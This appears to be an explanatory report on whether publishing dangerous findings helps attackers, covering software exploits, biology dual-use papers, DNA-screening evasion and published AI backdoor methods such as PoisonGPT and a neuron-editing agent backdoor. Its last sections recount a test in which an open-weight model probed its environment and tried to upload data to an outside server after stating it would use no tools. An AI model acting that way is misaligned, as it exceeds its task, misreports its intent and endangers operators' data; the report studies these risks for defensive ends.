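Researchers also publish general-purpose attack tools, which companies use to test their own defenses. Critics say that these tools save criminals the work of writing their own. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to find out who was using them. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he fingerprinted the code of 80 public projects and searched for matches in a database of millions of malicious programs. He added 29 more tools from other companies' reports and drew a map linking the tools to known groups of attackers.

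Groups at every level of skill used public tools. The least skilled copied code without understanding it and left in text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the code they took. Groups working for governments could write their own tools, but some still used public ones to hide their identity. Turla, a spying group, began its intrusions with Metasploit, a publicly available tool, so if an intrusion failed, investigators found nothing that pointed to Turla.

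Defenders also gained something. Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, showed how to build detection signatures from the public code, which attackers find harder to disguise than text. Intezer used the map to find malicious programs that almost no antivirus product had caught. These programs came from Lazarus, another well-known group.

The map shows that attackers use published tools, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. Litvak remained undecided about whether releasing such tools was right, and said nobody had hard data on the benefits. He was most doubtful about complete packages, because they contain everything an intruder needs.

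Litvak's detection method works only when attackers reuse code. If people who plant backdoors in AI models copy a published set of poisoned examples, developers could search their training data for those examples. That search would miss new examples that an attacker wrote after reading the paper.

### From a published idea to a real attack

Three older publications are closer to the backdoor research than an ordinary software flaw is, because each described a new kind of malicious program.

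In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a way into a computer by altering a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The altered compiler added a secret password whenever it processed the Unix login program. It also put the alteration back in when it processed a clean copy of its own source code. A programmer could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong. People who download an AI model similarly cannot tell what it will do by reading its weights.

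Thompson had taken the idea from an Air Force security review that was already ten years old, so a determined government did not need his lecture. Attackers later tampered with programming tools in several cases. In 2009 antivirus companies found Induc, a virus that altered the tools for the Delphi language so that programs built with them carried the virus. In 2015 someone circulated altered copies of Apple's programming tools in China, and infected apps reached Apple's own store. In a 2020 attack that the US government attributed to Russian intelligence, intruders inserted malicious code into the software of a company called SolarWinds while the company was building it. Nobody has shown that any of these attackers used Thompson's lecture, and none of them needed his full trick.

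Defenders took much longer to respond than a 90-day deadline would suggest. In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a practical test for an altered compiler. The tester rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source code, starting with a different compiler, and checks whether the result is identical to the original. The test depends on the same source code producing exactly the same program each time. It would be hard to use on a large AI model, which costs far more to rebuild and rarely comes out with exactly the same weights.

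In their 1996 paper *Cryptovirology*, Adam Young and Moti Yung described modern ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. An extortion program from 1989 had failed partly because experts could recover the key from the program. Young and Yung pointed out that public-key cryptography, which uses one key to lock data and another to unlock it, would let the extortionist keep the unlocking key out of the program. They built a working version in the laboratory and suggested countermeasures.

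Criminals were using the method by 2006, and it became a big business after a program called CryptoLocker appeared in 2013. There is no known evidence that the criminals behind CryptoLocker had read Young and Yung's paper. Public-key cryptography had been in textbooks for years, and a competent programmer could have combined it with the earlier kind of extortion. The long delay suggests that criminals lacked something other than the idea, probably a safe way to collect the money, which bitcoin later gave them. Defenders had at least ten years' warning and a simple remedy, which was to keep backups where an attacker could not reach them, but many organizations did not do it. In a 2017 article looking back on their work, Young and Yung complained that people had neglected the threat.

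In the third case, a Turkish security researcher named Utku Sen put the complete code of a small ransomware program called Hidden Tear online in August 2015 and described it as educational. Criminals copied it within months. In January 2016 the security company Trend Micro reported a version spreading through a hacked website in Paraguay, and other versions followed.

Sen said he had deliberately left a weakness in the encryption so that victims could recover their files. This worked for some victims, and other researchers built free recovery tools. But the people who copied the program also changed it. In the Paraguayan version, a mistake made the key unrecoverable, so even the criminals could not have restored the files. Sen had also built a hidden way to retrieve the keys into a second program, EDA2. That safeguard failed when a hosting company deleted the data from a server criminals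 were using. The criminals then demanded that he take Hidden Tear down.

Of the three publications, only Sen's included finished code from the start, and it is the only one that attackers certainly used. Thompson's compiler code did not become public until 2023. The pattern fits the expectation that code helps people who could not have written it themselves. However, a borrowed idea leaves almost no trace, while copied code is easy to recognize, so attackers may have used the other two publications without anyone noticing. It is also unclear how much extra harm Hidden Tear did, since ransomware was already common in 2015 and some of the people who copied it might have found another program.

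### The PHP leak of October 2026

A recent case shows how hard it can be to keep an embargo. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws that could let a stranger run programs on a web server.

An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's developers knew of no way to use it for an attack and worried that fixing it would break other software, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The flaw later proved exploitable when the security firm Calif developed working attacks with some help from AI, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*.

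TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) gives the timeline. Calif found the problem on August 11 while working in an OpenAI program to improve the security of open-source software. OpenAI and another security company, Wiz, each found it independently in the following weeks. They and the PHP maintainers planned to release the patch on October 22.

On October 20 the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate on internet forums. The person responsible later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. People immediately started looking for the flaws and trying to write exploit code. This was an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because learning that the flaws existed was enough to make people search for them.

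The maintainers moved the release forward by a day, but the embargo kept failing. Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, then published packages containing it more than six hours before the release. An attacker could study the patch during those hours while most PHP users had no access to it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports did not hold up.

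At least one person outside the group may already have known about the flaws. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, and so before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If someone did know, waiting for the planned date was less safe than it looked, though it protected users from the much larger number of people who did not know.

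Governments took websites offline while they installed the patches, including more than 30 services in the United Kingdom. Whittaker wrote on October 30 that a wave of mass attacks had been "largely averted". But Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government.

By December people were arguing about whether the danger had justified the alarm, a question Irei (2026) raises in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The small number of known victims doesn't settle it, because there would have been few victims either if the shutdowns and quick patching worked or if the flaws were harder to use than people feared.

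### How much time defenders have now

The PHP embargo broke after ten weeks, well short of 90 days. The independent discoveries may matter more than the leak, because if three teams can find the same flaw within weeks of each other, a criminal with similar AI tools might too, and a long embargo would then protect users less.

The security firm Searchlight Cyber described a similar case in 2026 involving WordPress, the software behind about a third of websites. One of its researchers produced a working attack with a $25 AI experiment, but had to choose where to look, direct the model and check the results. Attackers had already been using one of the flaws involved for two months. The software company Elastic reported that other people's exploit code appeared online within hours of the disclosure, and it also saw real attacks.

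Attacks on cPanel, a program for managing web servers, followed a slightly different pattern. Field notes from rfxn describe 17 days of quiet probing before the company disclosed the flaw, then a 72-hour surge. In both cases, publication brought in many more attackers, though the first ones did not get the idea from it. It also gave defenders their first chance to respond.

These cases show that defenders may have only hours, but not how much of the change is due to AI. Attackers also moved within hours when the Log4Shell flaw became public in 2021. Talos, Cisco's security research group, says that Log4Shell was still among the most exploited flaws more than four years later. Many organizations are so slow to install patches that a faster attack makes little difference to them.

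AI can also write patches. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on attacking and repairing the same flaws. Of 209 flaws that were already public, GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120, while an older OpenAI model did slightly better at repair than at attack. The team also tested the agents on five pieces of software with flaws whose details were not public, so the models could not have seen the answers. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of these and lower in three.

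In 92 of 524 tests run after a defending agent had blocked the original attack, another attack still worked. Checking patches less in order to release them faster would therefore risk missing such failures. The scores do not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, because the researchers chose software they knew well and because a successful repair is not directly comparable to a successful attack. But the scores do suggest that defenders cannot count on AI to write a good patch as quickly as it finds a way to attack.

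A shorter deadline would give others less time to find a flaw, but it would also leave less time to test the fix. The best length depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how quickly users can install the fix. A single deadline probably won't suit both a web browser, which updates itself, and PHP, which often reaches servers through other companies.

### Warning people without telling them why

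Officials took a different approach around the beginning of December 2026, after learning of new discoveries about cryptography already in use. US officials urged a faster move to replacements without publishing the discoveries, and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discoveries were separate from research on newer cryptography that Anthropic published the same week.

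Withholding the details makes more sense here than for most software flaws, because replacing cryptography can take years and organizations can begin without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old kind. But a capable government can still learn from the warning that there is something to find, and outside experts cannot check whether the danger is real or suggest a cheaper remedy. It is too early to know whether the warning made organizations move faster, or whether anyone else has found what the officials are keeping secret.

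A similar warning about AI backdoors might prompt developers to check where their data and models came from, but it would do little to help anyone build a detector.

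## How does biology handle dangerous findings, and has restraint worked?

Biologists have generally been more cautious about publishing dangerous findings than computer security researchers, partly because they have no equivalent of a software patch. An infection can spread to other continents, and a vaccine usually takes years to develop, test and manufacture. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but more than a million people died before the vaccines were ready.

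Biological research can also do harm without an attacker. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* lists several accidents. In 1977 a flu strain from the 1950s came back, probably because of a Soviet vaccine trial or a laboratory leak. In 2003 and 2004, six people caught SARS in incidents at three laboratories. In 2015 the United States discovered that it had been sending out live anthrax instead of dead anthrax for a decade. Biologists therefore argue about whether to do an experiment as well as whether to publish it.

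### Five disputed papers

Much of the debate has been about five pieces of research. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to any of them.

In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 percent of the people it infected before a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it. Some readers feared that the same change would let smallpox escape its vaccine. The researchers published their result openly. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Other scientists at the same institution argued that the result was predictable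 and that the team should not have tried the experiment. Defenders learned that a vaccine alone might not stop an engineered smallpox virus, and some began looking for drugs that would.

In 2005 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rebuilt the flu virus that had killed at least 50 million people in the 1918 pandemic, to learn what had made it so deadly. Another team published the last parts of its genetic sequence at the same time. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that the government had recently set up to advise on research that people could misuse, reviewed the work shortly before publication and supported publishing it. In the *New York Times*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publishing the sequence "extremely foolish". Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, argued that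 a government that wanted to stop a paper would have to classify it. Defenders could use the rebuilt virus to test their medicines, and experiments in mice later found that the vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic also protected against the 1918 virus.

The fiercest dispute was over H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. Of 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018, 454 died, though doctors probably missed many mild cases. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reported versions of the virus that could spread between laboratory mammals. That December, NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials hoped to give those details to scientists with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a working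 system for deciding who qualified.

Experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication, and in March 2012 NSABB changed its mind after reading revised versions of the papers. Both papers were published in full by June, about half a year after the board's first recommendation. By then newspapers around the world had reported that such a virus was possible. Flu researchers also stopped this kind of experiment for about a year. Defenders got a list of mutations to look for in wild and farmed birds, although critics doubted that anyone was testing enough birds quickly enough to use it.

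In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that the lack of a treatment was also a reason to share the sequence, since withholding it left fewer laboratories able to develop one. Other laboratories later received the bacteria and found that the toxin resembled a mixture of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. Government scientists published the genome at the end of 2014, a little over a year after the first reports. Withholding the sequence may have kept it from someone dangerous, but it also delayed the finding that an existing antitoxin worked.

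In January 2018 Canadian virologists described how they had built horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. A drug company had paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The journal *PLOS ONE* had its own committee review the risks before publishing the method. The news had been public since 2017, so waiting for the paper delayed only the details, by less than a year. Critics said that safer vaccines already existed and that the paper would help someone build smallpox itself. Defenders gained a possible vaccine and clear evidence that guarding the last official smallpox samples was no longer enough.

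### The case for holding information back

Biology's best-documented attention hazard came from warnings about biological weapons, not from a scientific paper. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Journalists found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fell. Al-Qaeda went on to recruit scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but it lacked the necessary skill and materials, and there is no evidence that it produced a usable weapon.

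Lewis and colleagues mention this case briefly, along with an older one in which a promise not to do something was itself an attention hazard. When Western countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1920s, Japan concluded that they must think the weapons were useful and started its own program.

They argue for restraint by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the piece that is hardest to find helps an attacker most. That piece may be a practical technique rather than the headline result. Information is also more dangerous if it replaces something else an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. Its danger can grow after publication. A pathogen's genome was of little use to an attacker when nobody could build a virus from it, but it becomes more useful as made-to-order DNA gets cheaper.

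Like Shevlane and Dafoe, they consider what attackers could find out for themselves, and conclude that even a finding that is easy to discover may be worth withholding if many likely attackers are unskilled.

On these grounds, Lewis and colleagues judge two of the five cases differently. They think botulinum toxin would be hard to use to kill huge numbers of people, so the benefits of faster research probably justified at least limited disclosure. They would demand a stronger reason for publishing the mousepox result, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization and the result supplied a much larger share of the knowledge needed to make one.

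Lewis and colleagues advise more caution when the danger is uncertain, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. This advice is harder to follow when the disease might also arise naturally. If H5N1 was already evolving toward a form that spreads between people, hiding the mutations made a natural outbreak harder to anticipate. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors. But publishing the mutations helps human attackers, and we can't use a general rule about caution to decide whether publishing or hiding them is worse.

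### Scientists' objections to censorship

Many scientists think restrictions on publishing do more harm than the papers would, partly because nobody can clearly define which findings in biology are dangerous. An ordinary discovery about how a drug works may also show how a germ could resist it. A rule that covered every such discovery would cover much of medicine, but a fixed list of germs and experiments would miss any dangerous work left off it.

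Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer. The botulinum researchers were wrong about existing antitoxins, and others could correct them only after getting hold of the bacteria. Paul Keim, who had chaired NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, later wrote that it was unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons, warning that scientists can use security as an excuse to do so.

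Some scientists object to letting officials decide what is too sensitive to print. In 1985 the US government promised to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify anything it needed to keep secret. Under that policy, officials have to make a formal decision that they can be asked to justify, and cannot just pressure a journal informally. Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution. Others add that censorship can drive research underground, where nobody can check its safety, and that trying to suppress a paper at the last minute draws attention to it. Any interested attacker could learn from the argument over H5N1 which experiments the experts feared most.

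These are good objections to broad or late secrecy, and the botulinum case supports them. They are weaker objections to sharing the details only with qualified scientists, since most people who needed to know the H5N1 mutations worked in known laboratories and health agencies. Officials tried to set up a similar system in 2012 but failed because they had to invent it during a crisis.

### Reviewing experiments before they start

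Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding before the work begins how to handle a dangerous result. By the time a journal receives a paper, the scientists have done the experiment and perhaps described it at a conference, as Fouchier did. In 2003 the editors of leading journals agreed to change or reject papers whose likely harm outweighed their benefits, but they have rarely done so. NSABB could only advise. Funders have more power because they can refuse to pay for the research, and US policy has increasingly relied on them.

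| Date | US policy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on dual-use research, meaning work that people could use for good or harm | Funding agencies had to check for seven kinds of experiments on 15 dangerous agents |
| 2014 | Rules for institutions | Universities had to review such work themselves |
| 2017 | Guidance on pandemic pathogens | Government experts had to review certain experiments before funding |
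| 2024 | A combined policy | Replaced the earlier rules and covered more pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | The new policy | Banned federal funding for that research and dropped the list of agents |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. President Trump signed the 2025 order the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order set a 120-day deadline for replacing that policy, but the government took more than a year.

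The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires researchers to first state in writing whether their work could make a biological agent more dangerous. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits. An independent federal body then has about 90 days to recommend whether to fund the project. This body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who said their work posed no such risk. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

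Journals have a much smaller role in this process. The policy only suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for risky papers. But it does require reviewers to consider information hazards among the possible harms, and a researcher's safety plan may include warning a journal before submitting a paper.

The policy would now bar federal funding for work like the 1918 reconstruction, because it bans reviving extinct agents that could do serious harm. It would not have stopped the horsepox project, which a company funded in Canada. The government says it needs new legislation to cover private research in the United States.

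Scientists disagree about whether the new rules will help. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules think the wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy could prevent research the country needs for the next outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society would prefer to spend money on safer laboratories and better training. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that is right, the ban has so far held up a good deal of research very different from the five disputed papers.

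Federal agencies were supposed to give institutions detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force at each agency until its guidance and the new review system are ready.

### A flaw in DNA screening

The most careful disclosure in recent biology concerned a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a known toxin or virus, mostly by looking for similarity to dangerous sequences found in nature. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software no longer recognized it. They produced thousands of versions of the poison ricin. When two large DNA companies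 tested these versions, their screening software did not flag them, according to an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast.

The team worked only on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous (The Tech, 2025), which makes it harder to say how serious the flaw was. But making them would have created a real hazard to answer a question about software. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises researchers to take as few steps as possible toward an actual biological hazard, and warns that making a controlled toxin could be a crime even for someone trying to improve security.

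Horvitz's team copied its response from computer security, quietly telling a few trusted people, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office, and working with the companies affected. The makers of the main screening programs had a first fix within a week or two. To find out whether it worked beyond ricin, the team spent the following months testing 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Around July 2024, it explained the flaw and the improved software to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and other organizations in ten countries. The team made the flaw public that December by posting a first version of its paper.

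The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025. It reported that the updated programs were much better at catching the redesigned proteins most likely to work. News reports at the time said about 3 percent of these still got through.

Deciding what to publish took far longer than fixing the software. Some experts the team consulted wanted everything published so that people could build better defenses, while others wanted almost nothing published. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month and then spent nearly two years working out how to release it.

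The team and the journal settled on managed access, a kind of system that officials lacked in 2012. The published paper contains more data than the 2024 version, but the team held back the redesigned sequences, the records of which ones the screening programs had caught, and the code, all of which could save an attacker work. Researchers who want any of this material apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, and give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of experts then decides. Approved applicants sign an agreement that restricts sharing, and anyone refused is told why and can respond. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and that the material can become public once the danger has passed.

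Most of what we know about the project comes from the people who ran it, who naturally think it went well. They have not yet reported how many people applied, how many were refused, or whether anyone used the material to build a better defense. But the central claim does not depend only on the organizers' word, because several competing companies tested and changed their own software.

Unlike the earlier cases, this disclosure concerned a flaw that programmers could fix by updating software, and DNA orders pass through a limited number of companies that use similar software. But the fix helps only at companies that screen orders, so an attacker who reads about the flaw can look for a supplier that does not. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that two decades of voluntary measures have left too many gaps, and estimates that about 80 percent of commercial suppliers would have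 to screen before the risk fell meaningfully.

The fix may not last either. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, who co-wrote the paper, expects similarity checks to miss more dangerous proteins as AI tools design ones that look less and less like natural proteins. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, wants someone to repeat the study every six months.

Some scientists want managed access to start earlier, with the data used to train biological AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes restricting a small set of especially risky pathogen data, leaving nearly everything else open, and reviewing the restrictions regularly. That would avoid a last-minute dispute over each paper, but someone would have to predict which data will prove dangerous.

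### Does the absence of known misuse show that restraint worked?

The five disputed papers cannot show that restraint prevented attacks, because there was so little restraint. The mousepox, 1918 and horsepox researchers published their methods or sequences. The H5N1 details came out after about six months, and the botulinum sequence after about a year. If anything, the lack of known attacks is evidence that publishing was less dangerous than critics feared.

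The absence of known attacks after five papers is weak evidence, though. If each paper had a 45 percent chance of leading to a publicly known attack, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none. The record therefore rules out only very high risks, and people were also worried about lower ones. Suppose a paper had a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that killed ten million people. On average, that would be 10,000 deaths per paper, enough to outweigh a lot of scientific benefit, yet even 50 such papers would probably pass without incident.

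Cases of successful restraint would also be hard to find. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. Nobody could know whether such a decision prevented an attack. Harm from publication could also stay hidden, because a government that used a published paper in a secret weapons program would not announce it.

Attacks may be rare for reasons unrelated to publishing. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, sprayed anthrax in Tokyo. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who already had the bacteria and the training. These cases suggest that a lack of practical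 skill and materials has held attackers back more than a lack of published information, which supports the scientists who object to censorship.

That protection may be weakening. The horsepox synthesis showed that a team could get around one of the barriers, the difficulty of obtaining the virus, by ordering DNA. The 1918 flu sequence has been public since 2005 and nobody can withdraw it, so preventing its misuse now depends partly on whether DNA companies notice when someone orders it.

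## Have published backdoor methods been used in real attacks?

Researchers have published ways to plant backdoors in machine-learning models since at least 2017, when a team at New York University trained a road-sign classifier to misread stop signs with a small sticker on them. None of the best-documented incidents since then is a clear case of an attacker using such a method. As with the disputed biology papers, that could mean that attacks are rare or that nobody notices them, but there are more AI incidents to examine.

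In a clear case, investigators would find a deliberately planted behavior in a model in actual use. They would know who planted it, or at least that the person was an attacker and not a researcher. They would also be able to connect the attack to a publication, for example through copied code or reused poisoned examples. As with Thompson's lecture on compilers, that connection will usually be the hardest part to establish. A malicious backdoor in a widely used model would be important evidence even if nobody could find out where the attacker learned the method.

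| Case | Did someone plant a behavior in a model? | Was it an attacker? | Is there a link to a publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Yes, and put the model online | No, researchers did it | Yes |
| Microsoft's Lazarus, 2026 | Yes, in a demonstration | No, researchers did it | It is the publication |
| Malicious files on model-hosting sites | No, the files run ordinary code | Sometimes | Not to backdoor research |
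| DeepSeek's insecure code, 2025 | Probably not | No sign of one | No |
| Qwen's attempted upload, 2026 | Probably not | No sign of one | No |
| Companies' instructions to AI assistants, 2026 | No, the instructions went into the assistant's memory | Yes, companies seeking customers | Yes, to free tools |

### Demonstrations by researchers

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French startup, altered the open-weight model GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. Mithril used a published method for changing single facts in a model. Other scientists had developed the method while studying how models store knowledge. The altered model, PoisonGPT, answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, from an account whose name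 differed by one letter from that of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI.

This case connects a doctored language model to a publication more clearly than any other. The publication was not about backdoors, so a rule covering only backdoor papers would have missed it. But Mithril was developing a product to prove where a model came from, which gave it a reason to dramatize the danger. Mithril showed that it could put such a model online, but did not show that anyone would rely on it. The deception also depended on the misspelled account name, an old trick that requires no machine learning.

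MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. The catalog separates incidents from exercises, which are attacks that researchers carried out themselves, and it classes PoisonGPT as an exercise. People who cite the catalog sometimes miss this distinction. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, includes a 2023 ATLAS entry in a table of real-world threats and describes the AI models in it as poisoned. ATLAS lists that entry as an exercise by Trend Micro's own researchers. They found more than 1,000 AI models in online storage that outsiders could access, and much of that storage would also have let outsiders change the files. The researchers did not report that anyone had done so.

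In November 2026, Microsoft published a more powerful technique called Lazarus, which is unrelated to the hacking group of that name. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations, was enough to plant a backdoor. The altered agent behaved normally in standard safety tests but ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The technique requires no retraining, which removes much of the usual cost. An attacker still needs to be able to change the stored weights, for example by breaking into an account or the system where a company keeps its models. A defender who has the original weights can find the change by comparing the two versions.

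Microsoft said at about the time it published the technique that it had not seen attackers use it. This shows only that Microsoft had not caught anyone who had already had the same idea. The few weeks since then are too short a time to learn what attackers will do now that they can read about it.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two days after Microsoft announced Lazarus, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can make coding agents run malicious commands. Coding agents are a more attractive target than chatbots because they can act on a company's computers with whatever permissions the company has given them. However, explaining how such an attack can work doesn't show that anyone has been a victim of one.

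### Malicious files without a planted behavior

Attackers do use model-hosting sites, but mostly for a simpler attack than a backdoor. Some older file formats for saving models can also hold program code, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. An attacker can use this code to take over the computer, whether or not the model works. Verma and Patel cite a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or roughly one in 2,500.

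Some of the people who upload these files are probably not criminals, because security researchers also post examples to test the site's defenses. In early 2024 JFrog examined a file that tried to give a remote computer control of the victim's machine. The remote computer's address belonged to a Korean research network, so JFrog thought researchers might have been responsible, though it noted that researchers should not publish code that makes a real connection.

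News reports often call such files backdoored models, because in computer security a backdoor can be any hidden way into a computer. But the model's weights may be normal. A scanner can look for the program instructions without knowing how the model behaves, and newer formats that store only numbers avoid the problem. Programmers had known for years that the old formats were unsafe, so research on hidden misbehavior in models contributed little or nothing to these attacks.

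Attackers can also target the software used to build models. In December 2022 someone published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine learning tool. The package collected information from the computers of people who installed it. This was a standard software attack, and its victims happened to be AI developers.

### Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing

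In October 2026, it briefly looked as if someone had found a real backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, was testing the model. Alibaba had released it in August, and by late October people had downloaded it more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

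Cohere gave Qwen3.8 a task from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do security analysts' work. The model had to write a rule for detecting when someone downloads and runs a malicious script. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, it instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the computer had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

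Nothing reached Beijing, because Cohere was running the model in a closed test environment with no internet connection. The upload would have revealed little anyway. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that it contained only the test string, without the list of files or the network settings.

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* presented the incident as a warning to companies that think their data is safe if they run a downloaded model on their own servers. Many companies do think so, and the warning applies whether or not anyone planted the behavior, because an agent that uploads a company's files does the same damage either way.

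Cohere saw the behavior in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when it gave the model the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) included Cohere's estimate that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

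Cohere then tried to find out what had set it off. It wrote the beginning of a network command and had the model complete it hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of the completions, the model filled in an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal the keys. After Cohere added a little to the command, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share containing one on Cohere's list of suspicious addresses rose from 0.5 to 23 percent.

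These percentages are weak evidence about the original upload, even though they are much higher than one in 100,000. A model given half of a network command will usually complete it, and to do so it has to fill in some address. Critics raised this objection immediately. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help, which is true and is the reason the incident deserves attention.

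### Why outside researchers doubted that it was a backdoor

Most of the researchers who commented thought the model had picked up a habit in training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains how this could happen. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's own cloud service, a model could learn to save files there by default.

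Franzen reports that Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, wrote, "I'm guessing it's a training artifact." Karvonen pointed out that the task was about a particular transfer tool, which the model then used on a rare occasion. The AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether people would be equally suspicious if a Cohere model trained in Cohere's environment wrote code that pointed back to it. Others thought the model was imitating the suspicious activity to test its rule. That explanation fits less well because the rule was meant to detect a download, and the model attempted an upload.

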